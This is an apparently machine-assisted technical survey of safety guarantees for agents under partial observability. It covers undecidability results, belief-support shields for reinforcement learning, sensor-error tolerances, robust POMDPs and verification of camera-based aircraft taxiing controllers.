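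An algorithm may approximate a probability ever more closely and still be unable to determine whether it exceeds a threshold. If the best probability of staying safe is exactly 0.9, for example, closer approximations will never settle whether it exceeds 0.9. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved such threshold problems undecidable in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999).

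Much planning research avoids the worst cases by discounting later rewards. After enough steps, the remaining rewards hardly matter, so an algorithm can approximate the best total as closely as one likes. Safety requirements usually have no discount, because a fall at step 1,000 is as bad as a fall at step 1.

### Why no algorithm can find the best probability

With a limit on the number of steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and in principle one could try them all. Without a limit, a longer history may always help, as it does at the river. This suggests that the problem is hard but does not prove it undecidable. The undecidability proof translates a question about computer programs into one about a blind agent, whose policy is a list of actions.

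Take a program that keeps its data in counters. The agent has to spell out a complete run of the program, from start to halt, and the environment has to check it. A false run contains a step where a counter has the wrong value, so the check comes down to testing whether two numbers n and m are equal. The environment has finitely many states and cannot store arbitrarily large numbers, but it can toss coins while the agent counts them out. Consider two events:

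- X: the environment picks one of the two numbers at random, tosses two coins for each unit of that number, and gets only heads.
- Y: the environment tosses one coin for each unit of both numbers, and gets only heads.

Their probabilities are

P(X) = (4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ) / 2 and P(Y) = 2⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ᵐ.

If n = m, X and Y are equally likely. Otherwise X is at least 1.25 times as likely as Y, and using more coins per unit can make this ratio arbitrarily large. If a run needs several comparisons, X and Y each count only if they happen in every comparison.

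Both events are rare, so the agent has to repeat the run until a fixed number of them have occurred. The environment then moves to the goal if both kinds have occurred. If the program halts, the agent can spell out the true run and reach the goal with probability close to 1. If it never halts, every complete run the agent could spell out contains an error, so X occurs far more often than Y and the probability of reaching the goal stays close to 0. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

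Even a rough estimate of the best probability cannot always be computed, because no algorithm can always distinguish a best probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3. Fijalkow and colleagues trace this result to Condon and Lipton (1989).

### When the agent must succeed with certainty

The problem becomes decidable if the agent must reach its goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. The exact belief then no longer matters. Let f(s) be the probability that a policy leads to a bad state if the world is now in state s. For an agent with belief b, the probability is

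Σ b(s) · f(s),

where the sum runs over all states. No term is negative, so the sum is 0 exactly when f(s) = 0 for every s with b(s) > 0. These states form the belief support. Changing their probabilities cannot turn a risk of zero into a positive one, or the reverse, as long as the support stays the same. The same argument applies to reaching the goal with probability 1.

There are infinitely many beliefs but at most 2^|S| − 1 supports, so an algorithm can treat each support as a state of a finite MDP. The number of supports can still grow exponentially with the number of states, which makes the problem hard.

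If the agent has support B, takes action a and observes z, its new support is

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, z) > 0}.

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. There is a wall to the left of cell 1, and cell 5 is a pit. Each move takes the robot one cell in the chosen direction, or two if it slips, unless the wall stops it. The robot senses only whether it has fallen into the pit.

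| Move | Where the robot may be, if it has not fallen |
|---|---|
| None yet | {1} |
| Right | {2, 3} |
| Left | {1, 2} |
| Right | {2, 3, 4} |

Another move to the right would take the robot from cell 2 to 3 or 4, from cell 3 to 4 or 5, and from cell 4 to 5. The robot might fall, so a policy that must never let it fall has to send it left here, even if it is in cell 2. The robot can safely go right only when it can rule out cells 3 and 4.

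At the river, the support always contains a state where the left bridge is broken and a state where the right bridge is broken. Even a hundred reports of "left" would not remove either state, because every report could be wrong. No policy therefore succeeds with certainty, and an analysis based on supports treats an agent that inspects many times the same as one that picks a bridge by tossing a coin.

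### Bounds from a finite part of the beliefs

When certainty is impossible, a tool can still compute bounds on the best achievable probability, as Storm did for the orchard game. Storm starts from the initial belief, computes the beliefs that can follow each action and observation, and stops at some limit. It then needs estimates for the beliefs it reached but did not expand.

For a lower bound, Bork and colleagues compute how well a fixed policy does from each edge belief, since the best policy does at least as well. The simplest upper bound is how well the agent could do if it saw the true state from then on, since extra information can't make the best achievable result worse.

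Suppose a tool explores two inspections at the river. If they agree, which happens with probability 0.82, crossing succeeds with probability 81/82. If they disagree, the tool stops exploring and uses a simple fallback policy, which inspects once more and follows the new report. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9. The lower bound is therefore

0.82 · 81/82 + 0.18 · 0.9 = 0.972.

The upper bound is 1, because an agent that saw the state would never fall. Exploring more inspections raises the lower bound toward 1. Each lower bound comes with a policy that achieves it.

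Replacing an edge belief with nearby beliefs from a fixed grid gives tighter bounds. For an upper bound, the belief is written as a weighted average of grid beliefs, and their values are averaged with the same weights. This is equivalent to telling the agent which grid belief is correct, so the result can't be an underestimate. For a lower bound, a method that Bork and colleagues call belief clipping removes a little probability from some states so that the rest matches a grid belief, and counts the removed probability as failure. An optimiser finds the smallest amount that can be removed to get a match.

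In their tests, the method handled models with tens of thousands of states, and the lower bounds were mostly less than 10% off. The bounds are valid wherever the exploration stops, but they are not guaranteed to meet. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for a robot that must avoid holes forever and cannot tell the safe cells apart. On five-by-five grids, Storm explored about 18 million beliefs but found only policies with a guaranteed safety probability of 0, because its method could not guarantee safety from the edge beliefs. Controllers with a single node stayed safe with probability above 0.5.

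### Learning a controller and then checking it

Chakraborty and colleagues look for a controller that stays safe forever with probability above a threshold α. Their method, CPLUS, combines a planner that works by sampling with a model checker:

1. Ask the planner what it would do after various histories. The planner simulates possible futures and picks the most promising action.
2. Build a controller by merging histories after which the planner's answers agree.
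3. Compute the controller's safety probability with the model checker. If it exceeds α, stop.
4. Otherwise, collect runs that end in a bad state until their total probability is too high for the threshold. Find a point in these runs where the controller and the planner disagree, refine the controller there, and return to step 3.

In their example, a robot on a small grid cannot distinguish cells of the same colour. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. It must avoid bad cells and the edge of the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right, and the model checker finds a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 that the first four moves all succeed and take the robot off the grid. The corrected controller moves right three times, then goes up and down between two cells whose colours it can recognise. It succeeds if the first three moves all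 work, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so CPLUS returns it.

The planner gives no guarantees and doesn't need to, because the model checker verifies the final controller. However, the planner affects whether the search ends. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS finds a controller if the planner follows a policy that needs only finite memory and meets the threshold with a small margin.

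They also prove that finite memory is enough for this kind of requirement. A belief is secure if the agent can stay safe from it with certainty. Except with probability 0, every run that stays safe eventually reaches a secure belief. So if some policy stays safe forever with probability above α, then for a large enough number d, it reaches a secure belief within d steps with probability above α. A controller can copy this policy for up to d steps and, on reaching a secure belief, switch to a policy that stays safe with certainty. The second policy only has to track the belief support, so the whole controller is finite.

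A search through larger and larger controllers will therefore find one that meets the threshold if any policy does. If no policy does, the search never ends, and because the problem is undecidable, no algorithm can detect every such case.

The tests compare CPLUS with Storm's belief exploration and with PAYNT, a tool that tries controllers of increasing size. CPLUS and PAYNT had ten minutes per problem.

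| Task and required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes on five random 20-by-20 grids (0.5) | Solved none | Solved four, with one node each | Guaranteed probability 0 |
| Go right 50 times, then down (0.99) | 53 nodes, 139 seconds | No result | Probability 1 |
| Draw cards from a small deck and guess which one is duplicated (0.5) | 356 nodes, 225 seconds | No result | Probability 0.56 |

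PAYNT works well when a tiny controller is enough, but its search space grows exponentially with the number of nodes. CPLUS handles large controllers better but slows down when there are many different observations. Storm's policy can replace the sampling planner inside CPLUS, which cut the time for the second task to 23 seconds. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side.

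### When an observation settles the next state

Fijalkow and colleagues instead look for models in which approximation is always possible. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. The belief support therefore never grows, and an agent that learns the state knows it from then on.

The river has this property because which bridge is broken never changes and the agent observes the other two features. The robot in the corridor does not, because after a move from cell 1 it could be in cell 2 or 3, which give the same observation. The class also includes any system that behaves in one of several known ways, as long as that way never changes and is the only thing the agent cannot see. Researchers in conservation biology and medicine use this class when they are unsure which of several models is right.

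For every posterior-deterministic POMDP, the new algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching a goal to any chosen precision. It explores a tree of beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound, much as Storm does. The bounds of a simple exploration might never meet if the agent can go round forever in a loop of belief supports, as it can by inspecting at the river. The algorithm therefore treats two kinds of loop separately:

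- In some loops, certain observations are more likely in some states than in others. By staying long enough, the agent can tell these states apart with any desired confidence.
- In other loops, all the states in the support give the same observations with the same probabilities. The agent learns nothing by staying, and only finitely many beliefs can occur, so the algorithm only has to consider the ways out.

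Inspecting at the river is a loop of the first kind, so the best probability of crossing safely is 1 in the limit. If inspections were right only half the time, the loop would be of the second kind and the best probability would be 1/2. The support contains the same two bridges in both cases, so it does not determine the best probability by itself.

The result shows that the problem is solvable for this class, but not that it can be solved quickly, because the proven upper bound on the running time is triply exponential in the size of the input.

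### Shields on belief supports

The methods so far produce a policy before the agent acts. A shield works at run time and lets the policy choose any action within the limits it sets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields with reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

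A belief support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches the goal with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0. The shield tracks the support B and allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning support. In the corridor, if the only requirement is to avoid the pit, the shield always allows "left". It allows "right" at {1} and {1, 2} but blocks it at {2, 3}.

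Any policy that takes only allowed actions is certain to avoid the bad states, whether the actions come from a trained network or random choices. The shield also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer guarantee reaching the goal. It cannot make the agent reach the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will get there with probability 1, though there is no limit on how long this may take.

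Because the shield depends only on supports, its designer does not need to know any probabilities. The designer does need to know what is possible. Let P be the true transition function and P′ the one in the designer's model. For a shield that only has to avoid bad states, Carr and colleagues require that

P(s, a, s′) > 0 implies P′(s, a, s′) > 0

for all states s and s′ and every action a. The model must therefore contain every transition that can really happen. Additional transitions make the shield more cautious but not less safe. If the shield must also preserve a path to the goal, the two models have to agree exactly on which transitions are possible, since an invented transition could be the only route to the goal. The support update also uses the observation function, so the model must include every reading that each state can produce, again without its probability.

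In the corridor, the shield allows the same moves whether the robot slips 1% or 40% of the time. But if the designer forgets that the robot can slip, the shield will treat cell 2 as the only possible result of moving right once from cell 1. It will then allow a second move right, even though the robot may have slipped to cell 3 and could slip again into the pit.

Leaving a possible reading out of the model is just as dangerous. If the designer of a shield for the river treats inspections as perfect, the shield lets the agent cross after one favorable report, and the agent falls 10% of the time. If the designer includes the inspection errors, the shield never allows a crossing, because it cannot accept even a small risk. This kind of shield is therefore most useful where the agent can rule out danger completely.

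### Training with a shield and taking it away

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six tasks in small grid worlds, such as reaching an exit without meeting a faster robot or crossing a grid without running out of fuel. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

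| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the safety requirement in 63% of its training episodes and continued to violate it after training. The shielded agent had no violations, as the theorem predicts given that the shield's model was correct.

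In the last two settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. An agent that could never take a dangerous action had no reason to learn to avoid it, which explains the many violations after the shield was suddenly removed. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield applied at each step fell from 1 to 0, so the agent received occasional penalties while still partly protected. The low count of 27 is partly due to this longer protection, but the protection cannot explain the difference after learning, when neither agent had a shield. There were still five violations, and the guarantee ends when the shield is switched off.

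Shields often helped the agents learn their tasks too. In a maze with traps, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it experienced success much more often. The benefit was small in the task with the faster robot, where the shield rarely blocked anything and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. Moving at random led to the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

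Some agents also received the belief support as an extra input. This sped up learning, but less than the shield did, and it did not prevent violations. The support describes where the agent may be now, but an unshielded agent still has to learn from experience what each action could lead to.

When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the whole state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The tasks were therefore hard to learn mainly because part of the state was hidden. However, an unshielded agent that sees everything still has no guarantee of safety during training, because it does not know in advance what its actions will do.

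### Building a shield in parts

Computing a shield can take a very long time because there are so many belief supports. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part contains its own states and all states that the agent can reach from them in one step. Within a part, an agent that enters one of these border states stays there, and the neighbouring part covers what happens next.

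At run time, each shield tracks the possible states within its own part. Write Bᵢ for this set and νᵢ(Bᵢ) for the actions that shield i allows. The agent may take only the actions in

ν₁(B₁) ∩ ν₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ).

To see why this is safe, suppose an action could lead from a possible state s to a bad state. Some part contains s among its own states, so it also contains the bad state as a possible successor. The shield for that part blocks the action, and an action is ruled out if any one shield blocks it.

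| Task | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | Time for shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze with traps | 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Large maze with traps | 257 | 1.8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Crossing a large grid with limited fuel | 4,609 | Over 27 hours | 14 minutes |
| Intercepting a robot on a large grid | 49,235 | Over 27 hours | 1.3 hours |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. But among the models whose full size they list, the largest solved in parts has 49,235 states, just under five times the 10,368 of the largest solved whole.

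Agents with divided shields had no violations during or after learning. They reached their goals in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After training, the rate was 95% with either kind of shield and 40% without one.

The safety theorem for divided shields guarantees only that the agent avoids bad states, not that the shields for different parts will always have an allowed action in common. If the agent may be in either of two parts, and one shield allows only "left" while the other allows only "right", the agent has no permitted move. A single shield would have kept the agent out of this conflict because it considers both possibilities together. How often such conflicts arise depends on where the designer draws the borders between parts. The researchers drew them by hand in these experiments, and suggest automating the search for regions with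 few transitions between them.

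## How wrong can the sensors be before a guarantee fails?

A guarantee that relies on a sensor model can fail if the real sensor is worse than the model. At the river, the agent that inspects until one report leads by two fails with probability 1/82, or about 1.2%, if inspections are 90% accurate. For accuracy p, the same equations give a failure probability of

f(p) = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

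Suppose the designer guarantees a failure probability of at most 2%. If the inspections are only 80% accurate, the policy fails with probability 0.04/0.68 = 1/17, or about 5.9%, and the guarantee is false. Setting f(p) = 0.02 gives p/(1 − p) = 7, so the limit is p = 0.875. The guarantee therefore holds only if the true accuracy is no more than 0.025 below the assumed 0.9. This margin is narrow, since measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 0.025, with 95% confidence, takes around 550 test inspections.

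Waiting for a lead of three lets the policy tolerate a larger drop in sensor accuracy. Its failure probability stays below 2% until accuracy falls to about 0.785, a tolerance of 0.115, but it needs 3.7 inspections on average instead of 2.4.

### Finding the tolerance by bisection

Larger problems usually have no such formula. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for policies that are finite-state controllers. It is intended for designers who know that a sensor may drift or lose its calibration, but not by how much.

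Let O₀ be the observation probabilities in the model and O′ the real ones. For a given δ, the method considers every O′ with

|O′(s′, a, z) − O₀(s′, a, z)| ≤ δ

for all states s′, actions a and observations z. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and an observation that has probability 0 in the model must keep it. The tolerance is the largest δ for which the policy's expected total reward never falls by more than a chosen amount Δ. To apply this to safety, one can give each failure a reward of −1 and everything else a reward of 0.

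Increasing δ adds sensor models to the set and removes none, so the worst case cannot improve. If the policy fails the requirement at some δ, it also fails at every larger one. The tolerance is therefore a single cut-off between 0 and 1, which bisection can find by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval and keeping the half that contains the cut-off.

In the river example, the tests at δ = 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125 fail and the test at 0.015625 passes, so the tolerance lies between 0.0156 and 0.0313. Narrowing it down to one part in ten million takes 24 tests in total. Each test requires computing the worst case for one value of δ, and how hard that is depends on whether the sensor's errors can change during a run.

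### Fixed errors and changing errors

Kraske and colleagues distinguish two variants. In the sticky variant, the real sensor differs from the model in the same way throughout the run, though its error probabilities may depend on the true state and the action. In the non-sticky variant, the error probabilities may also depend on the history, as long as they stay within δ of the model's.

The terms come from *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates them with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probability from moment to moment. In an MDP whose uncertain probabilities are independent of one another, the best guaranteed reward is the same in both cases. The agent needs no memory there, so an opponent choosing the worst probabilities gains nothing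 by changing them when a state recurs. When part of the state is hidden, the agent uses memory, and the opponent can change the probabilities to exploit what the agent remembers.

In a rover example from Kraske and colleagues, a sensor whose errors depend on the history can do more harm than a fixed one. The rover can take a shortcut through sand or go around. It can cross the sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and otherwise it gets stuck. It measures size and then texture, each with 99% accuracy. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should go around. If it correctly reads "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it wrongly reads "small", a correct reading of "angular" sends it into the sand, while a second mistake would send it around. The most harmful sensor would therefore read "smooth" more often after "large" and less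 often after "small". A fixed sensor can't do this because its probability of reading "smooth" in this state doesn't depend on the earlier reading. For a 10% loss of reward, the rover tolerates an error of 0.108 if the sensor is fixed and 0.101 if it is not.

The non-sticky set contains every fixed sensor within δ, so the non-sticky tolerance is never larger than the sticky tolerance. It is also much easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that the errors need to depend only on the controller's current memory node, because the node determines everything the controller will do next. The algorithm can then choose the worst probabilities separately for each pair of state and node, which takes polynomial time. With a fixed sensor, the same probability applies at many nodes, and a change that lowers the reward at one may raise it at another. The sticky version is NP-hard, and the known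 upper bound on its running time is exponential.

The non-sticky search is much faster in practice. In the tiger problem with a horizon of five steps, it took 0.006 seconds, while the sticky search took 277 seconds. With a horizon of six, the sticky search ran out of memory. On the largest problem, the non-sticky search handled a chain of 1.5 million states in 31 minutes. A designer can therefore compute the non-sticky tolerance first and use it as a cautious estimate for a fixed sensor.

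At the river the two variants agree, because lower accuracy makes failure more likely whichever report is ahead.

### Equal risks with different tolerances

The next table gives non-sticky tolerances for three standard problems. In Baby, a carer decides whether to feed a baby based on its crying. In RockSample(5,5), the rover samples rocks on a five-by-five grid.

| Allowed loss of reward | Tiger | Baby | RockSample(5,5) |
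|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | 1 |

In the tiger problem, a drop in listening accuracy from 85% to 84.7% is enough to reduce the agent's reward by 5%. The penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one, so a few extra mistakes greatly reduce the total. In RockSample, the rover loses only 35% of its reward even at δ = 1, so most of its reward does not depend on how often the sensor is right. The percentages also depend on the designer's choice of zero point for the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward changes the total but not the loss. Tolerances are therefore hard to compare between problems.

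Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for a factory where half the parts are faulty. One is designed for an inspection machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is about 90.2% accurate. Each policy accepts about 1 in 100 faulty parts when its own machine works as modelled, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much larger errors. This advantage disappears once the designer is willing to accept so many faulty parts that the machine's accuracy no longer matters.

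In the river example, suppose one agent inspects once with a 99% accurate sensor, and another uses a 90.9% accurate sensor but keeps inspecting until one reading has come up two more times than the other. Both agents fail about 1% of the time.

| Failure limit | Tolerance with one inspection | Tolerance when waiting for a lead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.095 |

If the agent inspects once, each percentage point of lost accuracy adds a percentage point of risk. An agent that waits until one answer leads by two reports fails only if wrong reports outnumber right ones, so a small loss of accuracy adds less risk.

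This advantage disappears if the errors are not independent. Suppose the second sensor always repeats its first report, perhaps because dirt on the lens hides the same crack each time. It is still right 90.9% of the time, so a test that uses a different bridge for each inspection would not detect the problem. But the agent now reaches a lead of two after any two inspections and fails 9.1% of the time. Neither variant covers this error at the tolerances in the table, because after a wrong first report the accuracy of the second is 0, far more than 0.034 or 0.095 below the modelled value.

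### Policies for a whole set of models

A designer can specify which models are possible and look for a policy that does well in all of them, instead of testing a finished policy. A robust POMDP replaces exact probabilities with sets of possible ones, such as "between 0.8 and 0.9". The policy's guaranteed value is its value in the worst model in the set. If the set contains the true model, the policy's value in the real world is at least this high.

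If the sensor's accuracy at the river is between 0.8 and 0.9, waiting for a lead of three guarantees a failure probability of at most 1/65, or about 1.5%. Some sets of possible observation functions allow no useful guarantee. Suppose the sensor is 90% accurate but may have been installed with left and right swapped. A normal sensor with the left bridge broken gives the same reports, with the same probabilities, as a swapped sensor with the right bridge broken. Any policy therefore crosses left equally often in both cases, but crossing left is fatal in the first and safe in the second, so no policy can guarantee a failure probability below 1/2.

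Much of the research varies only the transition probabilities. This loses no generality, because a construction like the one that stores the last reading in the state turns uncertain observation probabilities into uncertain transition probabilities (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024).

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) computes a controller for one model in the set, then finds a model in which that controller does badly and uses it for the next round. Each round also computes the controller's worst-case cost over the whole set, so the final guarantee does not depend on how well the search went. In an aircraft task, the pilot's responsiveness and the other aircraft's chance of turning are known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The guaranteed cost was 103.3 in the median run, compared with 116.0 for the best earlier method and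 94.2 for an agent that could see the whole state. Training on a single model, or on random models from the set, sometimes worked as well but sometimes gave much worse guarantees.

Such guarantees also depend on whether the probabilities can change during a run. Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier methods and found that four let the probabilities change at every step, while two kept them fixed. One of the four was presented as handling a single unknown but fixed model, yet it allows the probabilities to change. The guarantee also depends on whether the opponent chooses the probabilities before or after seeing the agent's action. In one of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent can guarantee a reward of 150 if the opponent must choose before, but only 30 if the opponent chooses after.

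A designer may have a short list of candidate models instead of ranges, for example because experts disagree. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) looks for a controller that does well in the worst model on such a list. Hudák and colleagues tested their controllers on thousands of variants in this setting, but all the models shared one observation function. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues let the observation functions differ too in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025). They add the true model's number to the state as a hidden feature that never changes. The agent may then learn from its observations which sensor it has.

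The tests used seven randomly generated versions of a problem about protecting an endangered bird. Within an hour, the algorithm solved five versions when the models differed in their observation functions, two when they differed in their transitions, and one when they differed in both. Running time rises steeply with the number of models. On a three-by-three RockSample grid, handling two models together took about twice as long as solving them one by one, but handling four took 65 times as long.

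No algorithm can always decide whether some policy meets a given probability of success in every model, because none can do so even for a single POMDP. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) show in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that it is still decidable whether some policy stays safe with certainty when the transition probabilities can change at every step. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, like the corresponding problem for one known model.

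### An adversary who chooses each observation

To study attacks on neural-network policies, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the state-adversarial MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, an adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a false state ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the action takes effect in s. For example, B(s) might contain every camera image that differs from the true one by at most a small amount in each pixel.

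If the policy is fixed and memoryless, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP problem, as *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) explains. The adversary's actions are the false states, and its transition probabilities are

P̃(s, ŝ, s′) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The lumping test for the taxi's fuel gauge has the same form, with B(s) as the group of fuel levels that contains the true one. Storm's highest failure probability in that test is the damage that the worst adversary could do.

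Finding a good policy is harder, because the worst adversary changes with the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. The learned adversary may not be the worst possible one, so performing well against it is evidence that the agent is robust but doesn't prove it.

Here the limit applies to how far a reading can be from the truth, whereas δ limits how often readings are wrong. A policy that withstands every reading in B(s) may tolerate a gauge that always shows one litre too much, but that gauge is far outside any small δ if the model says it is usually exact. A gauge that shows an empty tank as full in one run out of a thousand may be within δ but outside B(s). At the river, where a report is either right or wrong, an adversary that could change the report at all could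 name the sound bridge as the unsafe one every time, and an agent that follows the reports would always fall.

### Errors outside the guarantee

| Guarantee | Errors it covers | An error it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky tolerance | One fixed sensor with every probability within δ of the model | A sensor that gets worse during the run |
| Non-sticky tolerance | Probabilities that change with the history but stay within δ | A sensor that repeats its first mistake |
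| Robust policy | Any model in the designer's set | A sensor that nobody included |
| Adversarial observations | Any reading in B(s), at every step | A rare reading outside B(s) |

The method of Kraske and colleagues also assumes that the transition probabilities are exact. δ covers only sensor errors, so no value of it accounts for a bridge that collapses while the agent is inspecting it.

Observations that the model rules out are a more serious gap, because they can make a policy look robust when it is not. The definition of δ keeps a reading with probability 0 at 0. Galesloot and colleagues make a similar assumption by allowing only ranges strictly above 0, so an event the model excludes stays impossible throughout the set. One reason for the restriction is that a controller may have no instruction for a reading its designer thought impossible, such as a blank screen, and the analysis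 then cannot determine what the agent would do.

Suppose the designer at the river assumes inspections are perfect, and the agent inspects once and follows the report. Wrong reports have probability 0 in this model, so no δ can introduce them. The set contains only the perfect sensor, and the search returns a tolerance of 1, the highest possible value. If the designer instead assumes an accuracy of 99.9%, the tolerance for a 2% failure limit is 0.019. A designer therefore has to give every wrong reading that could occur a positive probability before using the method on a policy designed for full observability.

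## What if a neural network does the seeing?

The sensor models so far list a probability for each reading in each state, but nobody can work out such a list for a camera from first principles. The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, which a verifier can calculate from the state. A camera image also depends on the light, the weather and everything else in view. A proof about an agent that uses a camera therefore needs a stand-in for part of the observation function, and the proof applies to the real agent only if the stand-in is accurate.

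### From state to image to estimate

Consider an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Its state s consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading. The camera turns s and the surroundings e into an image, and a neural network turns the image into an estimate of s, which the controller uses to steer:

estimate = h(c(s, e)),

where c is the camera and h is the network. The designer has a complete description of h but no formula for c. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, call modelling the environment the main obstacle to verifying such systems.

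Proving a property of h for every possible image would avoid the problem, but that requirement is too strong. Most possible images look like noise, and the network may output anything for them. Restricting the proof to realistic images would require defining, in pixels, everything that looks like a taxiway.

Researchers use four main kinds of stand-in.

| Stand-in | What it replaces | What it gives for each state | What the proof assumes |
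|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | The camera | A set of images | The set includes the real images |
| Error table | The camera and the network | A probability for each estimate | Errors occur at the measured rates, independently at each step |
| Contract | The camera and the network | A set of allowed estimates | The real estimate is always in the set |
| Conformal bound | The camera and the network | A limit on the error, with a chosen confidence | New runs come from the same source as the recorded ones |

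### Generated images

An early example of the first kind comes from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while a generator learns to make its images harder to distinguish. The generator G(s, z) takes the state s and two extra numbers z, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They trained the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

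Feeding the generator's output into the controller's network gives a single network, h(G(s, z)), with four inputs instead of 128, which existing closed-loop tools can handle. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10°, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards.

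The proof covers only images that G can produce. To check how well these represent the real ones, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image. The test showed that one generator, which they rejected, seemed to produce only views from between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have missed much of the runway. The test cannot detect what the training images themselves leave out. Those images came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

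The numbers z in a GAN also have no physical meaning, so a guarantee for a range of z does not describe any particular conditions. Akinwande and colleagues built an image model that instead uses physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own range. They also built a stronger verifier and tested it on an emergency-braking problem. With an existing GAN, it determined for every cell of starting states whether the system was safe, while the best earlier verifier could not do so for 38% of the state space. On a colour version that nobody had verified before, it did so for over 80% with the new image model.

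Their analysis lets the lighting change at every step, so, like a non-sticky tolerance, it may be too cautious if the lighting is constant.

Other recent image models simplify the variation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model with only one image per state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes image uncertainty with geometric transformations, whose effects it can bound.

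### Tables of measured errors

An error table leaves out the images and records only how often the network is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used one for TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They divided distance and heading into a few classes and compared the network's estimates with the true values for 11,108 images. The results for heading were as follows.

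| True heading | Images | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "left" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages play the part of the probabilities O(s, z) of a noisy sensor. If the controller takes action g(z) after estimate z, the chain's transition probabilities are

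Tr(s, s′) = Σ O(s, z) · P(s, g(z), s′),

where the sum runs over all estimates z. The size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network, and a model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

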